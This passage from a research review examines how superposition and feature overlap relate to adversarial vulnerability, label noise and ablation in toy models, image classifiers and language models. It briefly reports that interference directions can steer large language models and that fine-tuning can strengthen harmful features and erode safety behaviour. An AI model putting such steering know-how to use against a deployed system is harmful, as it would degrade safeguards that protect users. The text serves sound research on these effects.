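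Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, and Shi and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped noticeably where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In the networks that Gorton and Lewis compared closely, overlap was about half as large.

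Both interventions change something besides overlap. Making features sparser also changes the inputs on which the networks are tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the networks with sparser features look more robust, so the true effect of superposition would be larger than the one they measured. Adversarial training keeps the clean data fixed, but it optimizes directly for robustness and can achieve it in several ways at once. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that, for the same number of features per dimension, some arrangements of overlapping directions are more robust than others.

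A simpler explanation for the effect of adversarial training is that it makes some features not worth representing. Elimadi (2026) tested this in the same toy model in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using a distinction from Ilyas and colleagues between robust and "non-robust" features. Non-robust features are useful on clean inputs, but a small perturbation can overturn them. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and labelled the weak ones non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels, while the normally trained network kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels.

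The match is exact, but the experiment's design makes it likely. At a sparsity of 0.9, an average input has about three strong features present, each with a value near 5.7, so its length is about 9.5 and the attack is allowed a length of about 0.95. No weak feature exceeds 0.2. The attack is therefore much larger than it needs to be to erase or imitate any of them, and a network gains little by representing them. This supports Elimadi's explanation for features that are weak compared with the attack. It does not show whether adversarial training removes features from a large network for the same reason, and in a large network nobody can label the weak features in advance.

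### A classifier with a known right answer

Reconstruction error is an odd measure of vulnerability, because an adversarial example is normally an input that a classifier gets wrong even though its true class has not changed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task where the true class can be recomputed after every attack. Each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and computes a score for each class. An attack counts only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

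Suppose a network represents four classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 3 have opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4, and the two pairs are at right angles. Class 1's score is then its evidence minus class 3's, and class 2's score is its evidence minus class 4's. If the evidence for the four classes is (0.60, 0.55, 0.10, 0.10), classes 1 and 2 score 0.50 and 0.45, and the network correctly predicts class 1.

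Suppose an attacker changes each entry by 0.015, lowering classes 1 and 4 and raising classes 2 and 3. The evidence becomes (0.585, 0.565, 0.115, 0.085), and class 1 still has the most. But the scores for classes 1 and 2 are now 0.47 and 0.48, so the network outputs class 2. Half of the attack's effect comes from classes 3 and 4, which are irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2.

Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best attack always has this form in a linear network. To turn class a into class b, the attacker changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

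wᵢ · (w_b − w_a)

They then ran a standard gradient attack, which does not use this formula. The resulting perturbations had a cosine similarity to the predicted ones of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations had a similarity of about zero. Shi and colleagues point out that the formula holds for any linear classifier, so agreement with it does not by itself prove that superposition causes the vulnerability.

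In one of Stevinson and colleagues' controls, a network with as many dimensions as classes learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they added classes but kept the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

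The zero in 1,000 is not very surprising, because with perpendicular directions of equal length, this network adds up the evidence for each class, which is also how the task defines the right answer. Any change to the input that changes the network's answer therefore changes the right answer too. Overlapping directions do not always create a weakness. If three classes share two dimensions at angles of 120°, each score is 1.5 times the evidence for that class minus half of the total evidence. Half of the total is the same for all three classes, so the ranking remains correct and no attack can succeed. Overlap harms this kind of classifier only when it affects competing classes unequally, which is hard to avoid once many classes share few dimensions.

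### Why an attack can fool several networks

Adversarial examples often transfer: an attack designed for one network also fools another trained separately. Stevinson and colleagues reproduced this by changing the data. In networks with seven classes and two dimensions, they varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together, then tested attacks made for one network on others that differed only in their random starting weights.

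When evidence for the classes was independent, many arrangements of the seven directions worked equally well. Different networks learned different ones, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence came in linked pairs, linked classes were at right angles but the pairs could be arranged freely, and 33% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes in a fixed cycle tended to occur together, there was almost no freedom in the arrangement, and 98% transferred.

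This could happen even if the networks used different neurons, because rotating all the directions in a network together leaves the best attack unchanged. So two networks can look quite different to someone inspecting their neurons and still have the same weaknesses.

### Image classifiers

To test whether the same geometry appears in more realistic networks, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final class scores. Its width, relative to the number of classes, determined how much the class directions had to overlap.

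For each successful attack, they measured how far it pushed the image towards or away from each class and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the agreement. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car", for instance, also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship". The results below are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

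| Width of the narrow layer | Mean overlap between class directions | Correlation of predicted and actual pattern | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 at width 20 to 0.34 at width 100. The trend was similar on two other image datasets. The effect also appeared without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions that carried most of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

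Some correlation is expected in the narrowest networks, because when ten class scores all depend on two numbers, any disturbance must move them together in one of a limited set of patterns. More importantly, the correlation describes the form of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. Shi and colleagues report that adversarial robustness in these transformers stayed low and roughly flat as the width changed. Widening the layer removed most of the overlap between class directions but did not make the networks hard to attack. They may have had overlapping features in earlier layers or some other weakness. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

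Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the activations of different versions of ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier. Other researchers had trained these versions on ImageNet photographs against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer should be harder for an SAE to represent when it has more features and more of them are active at once.

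The researchers could not think of another change that would lower the reconstruction error. However, adversarial training might confine the activations to fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whatever the angles between features. In any case, the researchers changed robustness and measured a proxy for superposition. Nobody in these studies reduced superposition in a full-sized image classifier and then measured its robustness.

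### Adversarial training can increase the feature count

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used SAEs for a different measurement and got a different answer. They add up the activity of each latent over many inputs and divide by the total activity of all latents, which gives a share pᵢ. They then compute the entropy of these shares and the number of "effective features" F:

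H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

F = eᴴ

Four latents with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because rare or weak latents contribute less. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, N. A value above 1 means that the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons. On 100 toy networks where the correct value can be calculated from the weights, the SAE-based estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with that value.

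They applied this measure to networks trained against attacks of increasing strength. The networks ranged from a single hidden layer to ResNet-18, and the tasks ranged from telling two handwritten digits apart to sorting photographs into ten classes. Adversarial training reduced F only in some cases, though it should reduce F in all of them if superposition causes networks' vulnerability.

In two-class tasks, F rose to as much as double its original value, while in ten-class tasks it fell by up to 60%. The change also depended on capacity. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the last layers gained up to four times as many. This expansion disappeared when Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter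 of its width.

Bereska and colleagues distinguish a regime of abundance, where a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, from one of scarcity, where a network without spare capacity has to give some up. This distinction summarises the trend well but doesn't fit all the data. They don't explain why weak adversarial training often raised F in three-class tasks and stronger training lowered it again, or why some two-class networks had fewer effective features than three-class ones.

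Dropout gave a more uniform result. They trained small networks with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 on several parity problems, which ask whether the number of ones in a string is even or odd. More dropout always reduced the number of effective features, by up to 50%, and wide networks were less sensitive than narrow ones. Accuracy also fell, so some of the reduction may be because the networks learned less. But the result fits Marshall and Kirchner's argument that error correction uses up capacity. Training for redundancy may therefore reduce superposition while individual neurons remain polysemantic.

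### Why two measures of superposition can disagree

Gorton and Lewis report less superposition in adversarially trained ResNets, whereas Bereska and colleagues report more in the last layers. Both studies used SAEs. They used different image datasets, but their different measures of superposition are enough to produce such a conflict.

A hypothetical network has 100 equally common features, 16 of which are active on each input. After adversarial training, it has 200 equally common features, with eight active on each input. An SAE limited to eight active latents could include only half of the active features before training, but can include all of them afterward, so its error falls. Gorton and Lewis would interpret the lower error as less superposition, while Bereska and colleagues would interpret the increase in F from 100 to 200 as more superposition.

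Neither measure accounts for the angles between feature directions, which determine how much an attacker can gain. If the layer in this example has 400 neurons, all 200 features can be at right angles to each other. There would then be no superposition by the usual definition before or after training, even though F doubled. F/N would still be below 1, but a change in F does not necessarily mean that overlap has changed.

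Both measures also depend on how well the SAE works. A dictionary that is too large can split one feature into several latents and raise F, and a poorly trained one can leave features out. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks measured in the same way and not treating F as a literal count. The toy results are more reliable because the directions there are known. It is still unclear whether adversarial training reduces overlap in larger networks.

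### Robust networks with more readable neurons

If adversarial training did reduce superposition, it might also make neurons easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis cite evidence of this in image networks from a 2019 study by Engstrom and colleagues, in which adversarially trained models had more neurons that corresponded to concepts people recognise. Bereska and colleagues list related findings that methods meant to make a network's decisions easier to explain also made it more robust.

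Superposition could explain both. If features no longer have to share dimensions, each can have its own neuron, and an attacker has fewer indirect ways to alter any of them. However, if robust networks are interpretable because they represent less, it is hard to explain why F grows in networks with spare capacity. Bereska and colleagues suggest that such networks may replace brittle shortcuts with features closer to human concepts, or that interpretability improves only when capacity is scarce. They did not measure interpretability, so their data cannot show which explanation is right.

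Elimadi's account would make the gain in interpretability less attractive. A network that drops 70 of its 100 features is easier to interpret partly because it represents fewer things, and a researcher looking for a weakly represented concept would not find it. Elimadi leaves open whether the loss of superposition in larger robust models improves interpretability. The number of features also only partly determines how readable neurons are, because even features at right angles can be spread over many neurons.

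So adversarial training can increase both robustness and readability, which counts against a simple trade-off between them. But the 2019 evidence is about images and robustness to small pixel changes.

### Interference in language models

Language models show interference between unrelated concepts. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used existing SAEs for two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, to look for pairs of latents whose directions overlap although their descriptions are unrelated. A second language model wrote the descriptions, and the researchers compared them numerically. They then added one latent's direction to the model's activations and measured whether the predicted next tokens became more similar to those typical of the other latent.

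They did, and more so for pairs with greater overlap. The relation remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for any similarity between the descriptions. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M. A smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, which is deeper than both, gave an intermediate result on their main measure, so depth alone does not explain the difference.

This effect begins with ordinary interference, since the added vector shifts every readout that overlaps it. The experiment also shows that later layers do not fully remove the false signal before it reaches the output. However, the researchers could tune the size of the added vector to produce the effect, whereas the toy model strictly limits the size of an attacker's change.

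In a second method, Gong and colleagues fed the model text that strongly activates an interfering latent, computed a gradient from it, and added that gradient instead of the latent's own direction. The effects were about ten times as large, but they hardly depended on how much the interfering and target latents overlapped. The gradient for the target latent itself was even less effective than one for an unrelated latent. Gong and colleagues suggest that such gradients are not tied to the overlaps the SAE defines, and that SAE latents are partly arbitrary.

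They also report that interference patterns shared by the two small models can steer much larger ones, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and that inserting suitable text into the prompt also has an effect. This resembles the transfer of attacks between networks with the same geometry, but unlike Stevinson and colleagues, they had no networks with deliberately different geometries for comparison. Text in a prompt can also influence a model in ways unrelated to overlapping directions.

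Interference may also matter during fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a narrow task. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Minegishi and colleagues in which strengthening one feature also strengthened others with overlapping directions, including harmful ones. For Gemma-2 2B, removing the half of the fine-tuning data closest to toxic features reduced the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. Removing the same amount at random helped less, but a filter based on a language model's judgement worked about as well as the geometric one, so knowing the geometry gave no clear practical advantage.

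The toy attack also may not transfer directly to text. The attacker in the worked example changes 100 features by 0.01 each, but someone writing a prompt can only replace, add or remove whole tokens, and each token changes many features at once by amounts the attacker cannot set. An attack on the activations avoids this limit but requires access to the model's internals. A language model could therefore have a great deal of overlap that is hard to exploit through prompts, or the enormous number of possible prompts could still make it exploitable. None of these experiments tests which is true.

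Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that the importance of this mechanism in deep networks generally is unresolved. No general result shows that superposition makes networks more robust to either attacks or unfamiliar data. The strongest experiment against superposition removed it by giving the network more dimensions, which also changes the network's capacity. Separating the effect of superposition from that of capacity would require reducing the overlap in a language model without changing its size or harming its performance, and then attacking it.

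## Experiments that concentrate or spread concepts across neurons

Researchers have also studied robustness by keeping a network's size fixed and training its neurons to be more or less specialised, mostly in image classifiers. Their results on ordinary noise seem to conflict, since some found that less specialised neurons helped and others found that more specialised ones did.

### How much a network depends on single units

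In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set more and more units to zero in trained image classifiers, in several random orders, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. A unit was a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a feature map (the output of one filter at every position in the image).

Shuffling the labels of some training images forced networks to memorize those labels, because the images no longer predicted them. As units were ablated, these networks lost training accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels. They were also more sensitive to random noise added to every unit. Ablation disturbs only directions that line up with units, whereas this noise disturbs all directions, so the memorizing networks' greater sensitivity was not limited to directions that line up with units.

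The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, data order and learning rate. The five networks that did best on new images tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks, trained with 96 different settings, tolerance of ablation correlated with accuracy on new images at 0.914.

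Their explanation is that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something the network needs. This fits the argument that protection comes from unused capacity. But a network that separates the classes by a wide margin would probably do well on both measures, regardless of how it distributed its concepts.

Dropout gave only limited protection against ablation. Networks trained on shuffled labels with dropout rates of 10% to 30% kept their accuracy until roughly that fraction of units was removed, then lost it quickly. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such networks make only enough copies of information to withstand the dropout used in training. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, consistently made networks more tolerant of ablation.

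### Selective units and important units

To measure how specialised a unit is, Morcos and colleagues averaged its activity over the test images of each class and computed a class selectivity index:

SI = (μmax − μ−max) / (μmax + μ−max)

Here μmax is the unit's average activity for its preferred class and μ−max is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 5 for cats and 1 for everything else has an index of 4/6, or 0.67. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

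Selective units were no more important than others. In the network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Batch normalization reduced selectivity but increased the information each unit carried about the class, so units became informative about several classes at once. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying a network through its most selective units may mislead researchers.

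A vision transformer shows a similar gap for neurons that respond to noise. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a model that reconstructs satellite radar images, which contain grainy noise called speckle. They found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle and reset them to their values on a clean version of the same scene. This made the reconstruction slightly worse, recovering −2.5% of the quality lost to speckle.

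Resetting 64 other neurons, about 2% of the first MLP layer, recovered 44.1%. Singh and Krishna chose these 64 neurons by using gradients to estimate each one's effect on the reconstruction, then tested them on new scenes. When they held the 36 speckle-selective neurons at their noisy values, 96.5% of the gain remained. A neuron's responses were therefore a poor guide to whether the model used it, as with the French-detecting neurons that Gurnee and colleagues ablated.

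### Training networks to be less selective

Deleting a selective unit from a finished network does not show what would happen if the network had learned fewer such units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, controlled selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean SI

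They averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over layers. A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them, more strongly as the magnitude of α increases. They exempted the final layer because each of its units has to represent one class.

Their main experiments used ResNet18 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, with 20 random seeds for each value of α. They tested the networks on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as distortion, random pixel noise and changes in contrast, at five levels of severity. Average accuracy on these images was 13.5% without the extra term and 17% at α = −2, and it improved for all 15 kinds of corruption. Making units more selective had little effect up to α = 1 and reduced accuracy beyond that.

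Accuracy on corrupted images rose by about a quarter, but from a low baseline, and the best networks still misclassified five out of six. Less selective networks were also more accurate on clean images, so Leavitt and Morcos divided each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. Reducing selectivity still improved this ratio. A larger network, ResNet50, improved on 14 of the 15 kinds of corruption, and a smaller one trained on CIFAR-10 improved on 14 of 19.

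Adversarial attacks reversed the result. Leavitt and Morcos used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the loss, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this in small steps, here 0.0001 each with a limit of 16/255 per pixel. Under very weak attacks, the less selective networks were still more accurate because they had higher accuracy on clean images. As the attacks grew stronger, the more selective a ResNet18 network was, the higher its accuracy.

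ResNet50 showed the same ordering under both attacks. The ordering was less consistent in the CIFAR-10 network at the two highest levels of selectivity, where clean accuracy had already fallen sharply. Leavitt and Morcos found that uninformative gradients, which can make a network seem robust by giving an attacker no useful direction, did not fully explain the advantage of selective networks.

They also varied robustness and measured the effect on selectivity. Training on mixtures of altered images (AugMix) reduced selectivity. Adversarial training with PGD raised it, and training against stronger attacks raised it more.

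### Gradients and dimensionality

Leavitt and Morcos explain the reversal by how many units an attacker can influence. They measured how strongly each unit reacts to a tiny change in each image, using the length of the gradient of the unit's activity with respect to the pixels. For each unit, they divided the standard deviation of this length across images by its mean:

CV = σ / μ

In selective networks, units varied more by this measure, so a unit that reacted strongly on one image might hardly react on another. Units in unselective networks reacted more consistently, so an attacker can manipulate more of them on any given image. The final output of the unselective networks also changed more when the input changed slightly.

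Leavitt and Morcos measured dimensionality by counting the principal components (the main directions of variation) needed to explain 95% of the variance in a layer's activations. Less selective networks used more dimensions in their early layers. Disturbing an image also changed the activations along more dimensions in these networks, and attacks increased the dimensionality of this change much more than ordinary corruption did. They conclude that a distributed representation has a larger attack surface.

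The attacks and corruptions compared in the dimensionality analysis differed in size as well as in how they were chosen, which weakens the comparison. The attack was PGD with 40 steps of 0.0001, which can move a pixel by at most 0.004 if it starts from the clean image. This is about one brightness level out of 255, and many corruptions change an image far more visibly.

Leavitt and Morcos's explanation also fits the attack results better than the corruption results. Units that react more strongly and more consistently should make a network easier to disturb in general, yet unselective networks lost less accuracy to corruption. The hundred-neuron calculation does not explain this either, because spreading a concept helped an attacker but did not reduce independent noise. Redundancy could explain the smaller loss, but they did not measure redundancy.

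### What the selectivity index misses

Class selectivity only roughly measures how a concept is distributed, as shown by four hypothetical neurons in a network with 200 classes. Each neuron responds with strength 1 to the classes listed and 0 to the rest.

| Classes that activate the neuron | Number of meanings | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|
| One class | One | 1.00 |
| Two unrelated classes | Two | 0.99 |
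| The 100 classes photographed outdoors | One | 0.34 |
| All 200 classes | None that separates classes | 0 |

The polysemantic neuron in the second row scores almost as high on selectivity as the perfectly specialised one, while the outdoor neuron has one clear meaning but a low score. A penalty on selectivity could therefore encourage neurons that respond to properties many classes share, which would spread classes over more neurons without making those neurons harder to interpret.

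The index also doesn't measure how many neurons are selective for the same class. A network with one selective neuron per class and a network with ten per class have the same average index, but only the second can lose one of these neurons without losing a class. So the experiment doesn't directly vary either superposition or redundancy.

Leavitt and Morcos hesitate to generalise beyond convolutional networks trained on image classification, and say that applying their method to large numbers of classes is an open problem. A language model selects from many thousands of tokens, and most of the concepts a researcher would look for inside it are not tokens.

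Another way of measuring concentration gives the opposite result for attacks. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) concentrated a layer's weights in a few neurons, which makes the other neurons easy to remove. Suppose 100 neurons each have an incoming weight vector of length 1, so the squared lengths add up to 100. If four neurons share that total equally, each has a weight vector of length 5, and a disturbance aimed at one of them has five times the effect.

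Networks became easier to attack as Barsbey and colleagues increased this concentration of weights. This happened in fully connected and convolutional networks, in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, and in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and it persisted under adversarial training. Concentrated weights also made it easier to find a single disturbance that fooled a network on many images.

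This is consistent with Leavitt and Morcos, because a few dominant neurons need not be selective. If four dominant neurons had to distinguish 200 classes, each would have to respond to many of them. A network could also have one neuron per class while giving every neuron equally large weights. Calling a network's concepts "concentrated" is therefore not enough to predict how it will respond to attacks.

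### Classifiers built on monosemantic features

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Interpretability* that monosemantic features are more robust to noise. They started from contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. The usual contrastive loss depends only on dot products between outputs, so rotating all the outputs together does not change it. Training therefore does not favor features that line up with neurons.

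They obtained more monosemantic features in two ways. The first, non-negative contrastive learning (NCL), applies a ReLU to the outputs before computing the loss. The outputs can then no longer be rotated freely without changing the loss, and they become sparse, so that each tends to respond to images of one class. The second leaves the contrastive network unchanged and trains an SAE on its outputs. SAEs usually have more latents than inputs, but this one had 2,048 of each. It kept the 256 most active latents for each image.

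Zhang and colleagues then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them, replacing some training labels with random wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Wrong training labels | Ordinary contrastive features | SAE latents | NCL features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
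| 80% | 48.9% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

A model can learn from labels that are 90% wrong if the correct label is still the most common one for each class. With 100 classes, a cat is labeled "cat" 10% of the time and given each wrong label only about 0.9% of the time. On CIFAR-100 with 90% of labels wrong, the SAE gained 3.4 points and NCL gained 9.2, though NCL lost 1.7 points when all labels were correct.

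To study input noise, Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on clean images and tested it on images with uniform or Gaussian noise, and on sketches and stylised pictures. Both kinds of monosemantic features gave higher accuracy than ordinary features, and the advantage grew as the noise increased.

They also fine-tuned whole networks on small labelled datasets, with and without a ReLU on the final features. With 10% of the ImageNet-100 training images, the ReLU version was 3.9 points more accurate on new images, although it fitted the training images less well. With wrong labels, the advantage reached 11.9 points. The ReLU seems to have made it harder for the network to memorize the training data.

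These results do not show that giving each neuron one meaning causes the benefit. A linear classifier can undo any rotation, so aligning features with neurons should not by itself help it. The ReLU and the SAE also set many activations to zero, which a rotation cannot do. Removing weak activations leaves the classifier fewer accidental patterns it could use to fit wrong labels, and may also remove some noise.

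One observation by Zhang and colleagues bears more directly on meaning. They trained a classifier on ordinary contrastive features with 90% of the labels wrong, then looked at the most active feature for each image. When an image was classified correctly, a larger share of all the images that activated its top feature came from a single class than when it was misclassified. But classes that look distinctive are easier to classify and more likely to have a feature of their own, so this association could arise even if monosemantic features don't make the classifier more robust.

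### Fine-tuning a language model

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of their method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023. Developers often fine-tune such models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction from two thin matrices, A and B. For an input x, the corrected layer computes

y = W₀x + ABx

Their variant, MonoLoRA, applies a ReLU to the input of the correction, between the two matrices, and to its output:

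y = W₀x + ReLU(A ReLU(B ReLU(x)))

They fine-tuned the model on SST-2, which involves classifying sentences by sentiment, and on Dolly, a set of instructions with reference answers. The task score is accuracy for SST-2 and word overlap with the reference answer for Dolly. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so they also had two other models score how harmful its responses were (lower is better).

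| Task | Model | Task score | Harm score from ShieldGemma | Harm score from BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Before fine-tuning | 88.7 | 4.8 | 20.9 |
| SST-2 | LoRA | 92.8 | 7.9 | 20.6 |
| SST-2 | MonoLoRA | 94.8 | 3.5 | 20.0 |
| Dolly | Before fine-tuning | 10.2 | 4.8 | 20.9 |
| Dolly | LoRA | 14.1 | 6.1 | 23.8 |
| Dolly | MonoLoRA | 14.5 | 6.0 | 22.6 |

The benefit is clearest in the ShieldGemma score after training on SST-2. On Dolly, the two methods hardly differ by that score. "Robustness" here means keeping earlier safety behaviour during fine-tuning, not resisting noise or damage.

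The experiment also provides little evidence about monosemanticity. Zhang and colleagues measured how many activations inside the correction were zero (37% to 46%), not whether any of them had a single meaning. The original model also stays in place, with all its polysemantic neurons. Because of the final ReLU, the correction can only increase a layer's outputs. That restriction might limit how far fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour, whether or not its neurons become easier to interpret.

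### A theorem about label noise

To explain their results, Zhang and colleagues used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 40 features and 20 dimensions. The network had to identify the largest feature. One version represented 20 features without overlap and ignored the others, while another represented more than 20 in superposition.

The version with superposition did better on clean data, as expected, since the largest feature is one of the 20 ignored features half the time. The version without superposition did better when 90% of the training labels were wrong or when the test inputs contained Gaussian noise. The result for noisy inputs fits the bound of Thomas and colleagues, in which interference and noise reduce the same margin.

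But each feature in this experiment was present 80% of the time. In the earlier two-feature calculation, storing both features in one dimension at that frequency produces twice the reconstruction error of dropping one of them. The comparison therefore tests superposition under conditions where a network would be unlikely to learn it.

Their theorem concerns just two such features, x₁ and x₂, and one dimension. The label is 1 if x₁ is larger than x₂ and 0 otherwise. The monosemantic representation is x₁ and the polysemantic one is x₁ − x₂. Zhang and colleagues measure how well a representation separates the two labels by

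J = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are its averages for the two labels and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations. With correct labels, J is 6.2 for x₁ and 10.2 for x₁ − x₂. Wrong labels mix the two groups, which brings their averages closer and widens their spreads. The spreads of x₁ − x₂ widen more because its averages were further apart. Zhang and colleagues prove that x₁ has the higher J once at least 25% of labels are wrong. At exactly 25%, both values are about 2.1.

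However, J depends on the scale of the representation. Halving every value halves the numerator but divides the denominator by four, so J doubles even though the two groups are no easier to tell apart. Dividing by √(σ₀σ₁) instead removes this dependence. With 25% of labels wrong, the polysemantic representation then scores 0.88 and the monosemantic one 0.65. The polysemantic representation scores higher whenever fewer than half the labels are wrong.

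The theorem is true of J, but it doesn't show that a monosemantic feature supports a better classifier under label noise. In this task, the label depends only on whether x₁ − x₂ is positive, so thresholding that difference at zero classifies every example correctly. Flipping fewer than half of the labels at random does not change the best threshold. A threshold on x₁ alone is right at most 77% of the time.

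### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the label-noise results. Wrong labels affect what a classifier learns, whereas Leavitt and Morcos perturbed the images given to a trained network. Zhang and colleagues' largest gains concern memorization, which Leavitt and Morcos did not test.

Both groups tested noisy images, and the type of noise does not explain why their results differ. Reducing selectivity helped ResNet18 with all 15 corruptions, including random pixel noise much like the noise that Zhang and colleagues used. The two groups also have fairly similar ideas of a specialised neuron. Zhang and colleagues score a feature's monosemanticity as the share of its activating images that come from its most common class, which is similar to class selectivity.

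A more likely explanation is that the two groups intervened in different parts of the network. Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity in every layer except the last, and the changes in dimensionality they emphasise were in the early layers. Early layers usually detect edges and textures that many classes share, so rewarding class-specific units there may interfere with useful features. Zhang and colleagues made only the final features sparse, after the network has mostly separated the classes. A network could benefit from shared features in its early layers and sparse ones at the end.

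The training objectives also differ, in that Leavitt and Morcos used class labels to reward or penalise selectivity directly, while NCL and the SAE produced sparse features without labels and with little loss of clean accuracy. Moderate rewards for selectivity did not make ResNet18 noticeably worse on corrupted images, so the two studies' results conflict less over adding specialised units than over removing them. Neither study applied the other's method to its own networks, so these explanations remain untested.

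Evidence from transformers supports the importance of sparsity. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) describes vision transformers that keep only the k largest activations in each MLP layer and set the rest to zero. They were more accurate than ordinary transformers when 40% or 80% of training labels were wrong. With a suitable k, they also did better under Gaussian noise and two other kinds of pixel noise. These activations are inside the network, so the benefits of sparsity are not confined to the final features. But the experiment did not vary class selectivity, and a neuron that is rarely active can still respond to several unrelated things.

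The SAE results also suggest that robustness can improve without a network's neurons becoming more readable. Zhang and colleagues left the contrastive network unchanged, so its neurons became no more specialised, yet they gained 11.5 points under 90% label noise by training the classifier on sparse latents instead of the original outputs.

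## Deleting attention heads, layers and neurons in language models

Researchers have ablated single neurons, attention heads and whole layers of language models, and performance often drops surprisingly little. This could be because the model stores the same information in several places. It could also be because of self-repair, in which later components compensate for the missing ones, and this can happen even if the model stores no redundant copies.

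### What replaces a deleted component

Researchers delete a component of a transformer by overwriting what it adds to the residual stream. Zero ablation replaces this output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input.

Zero, mean and resample ablation can each disturb the model in a different way. If a component always adds roughly the same large vector, later layers come to depend on it, and zero ablation removes it. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, but the average may be a vector the component never produces. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different text, which carries information about that text, so the result depends on which text is used.

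The choice between mean and zero ablation can determine whether a deletion weakens or strengthens a signal. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have the value 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, which later layers use to tell them apart. Mean ablation sets it to 2, halfway between, and removes the signal. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is lower than its value on false statements. Measured from the midpoint of 2, this reverses the signal on true statements and doubles it on false ones.

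Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. They pair each statement with a partner that differs only in being true or false. If m is the midpoint of the neuron's two values and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own, then setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the signal at its normal value, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal from the other statement in the pair. In the invented example, zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one. Deleting a neuron therefore applies a different dose to every pair of statements, and the experimenter chooses none of them.

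### Direct and total effects

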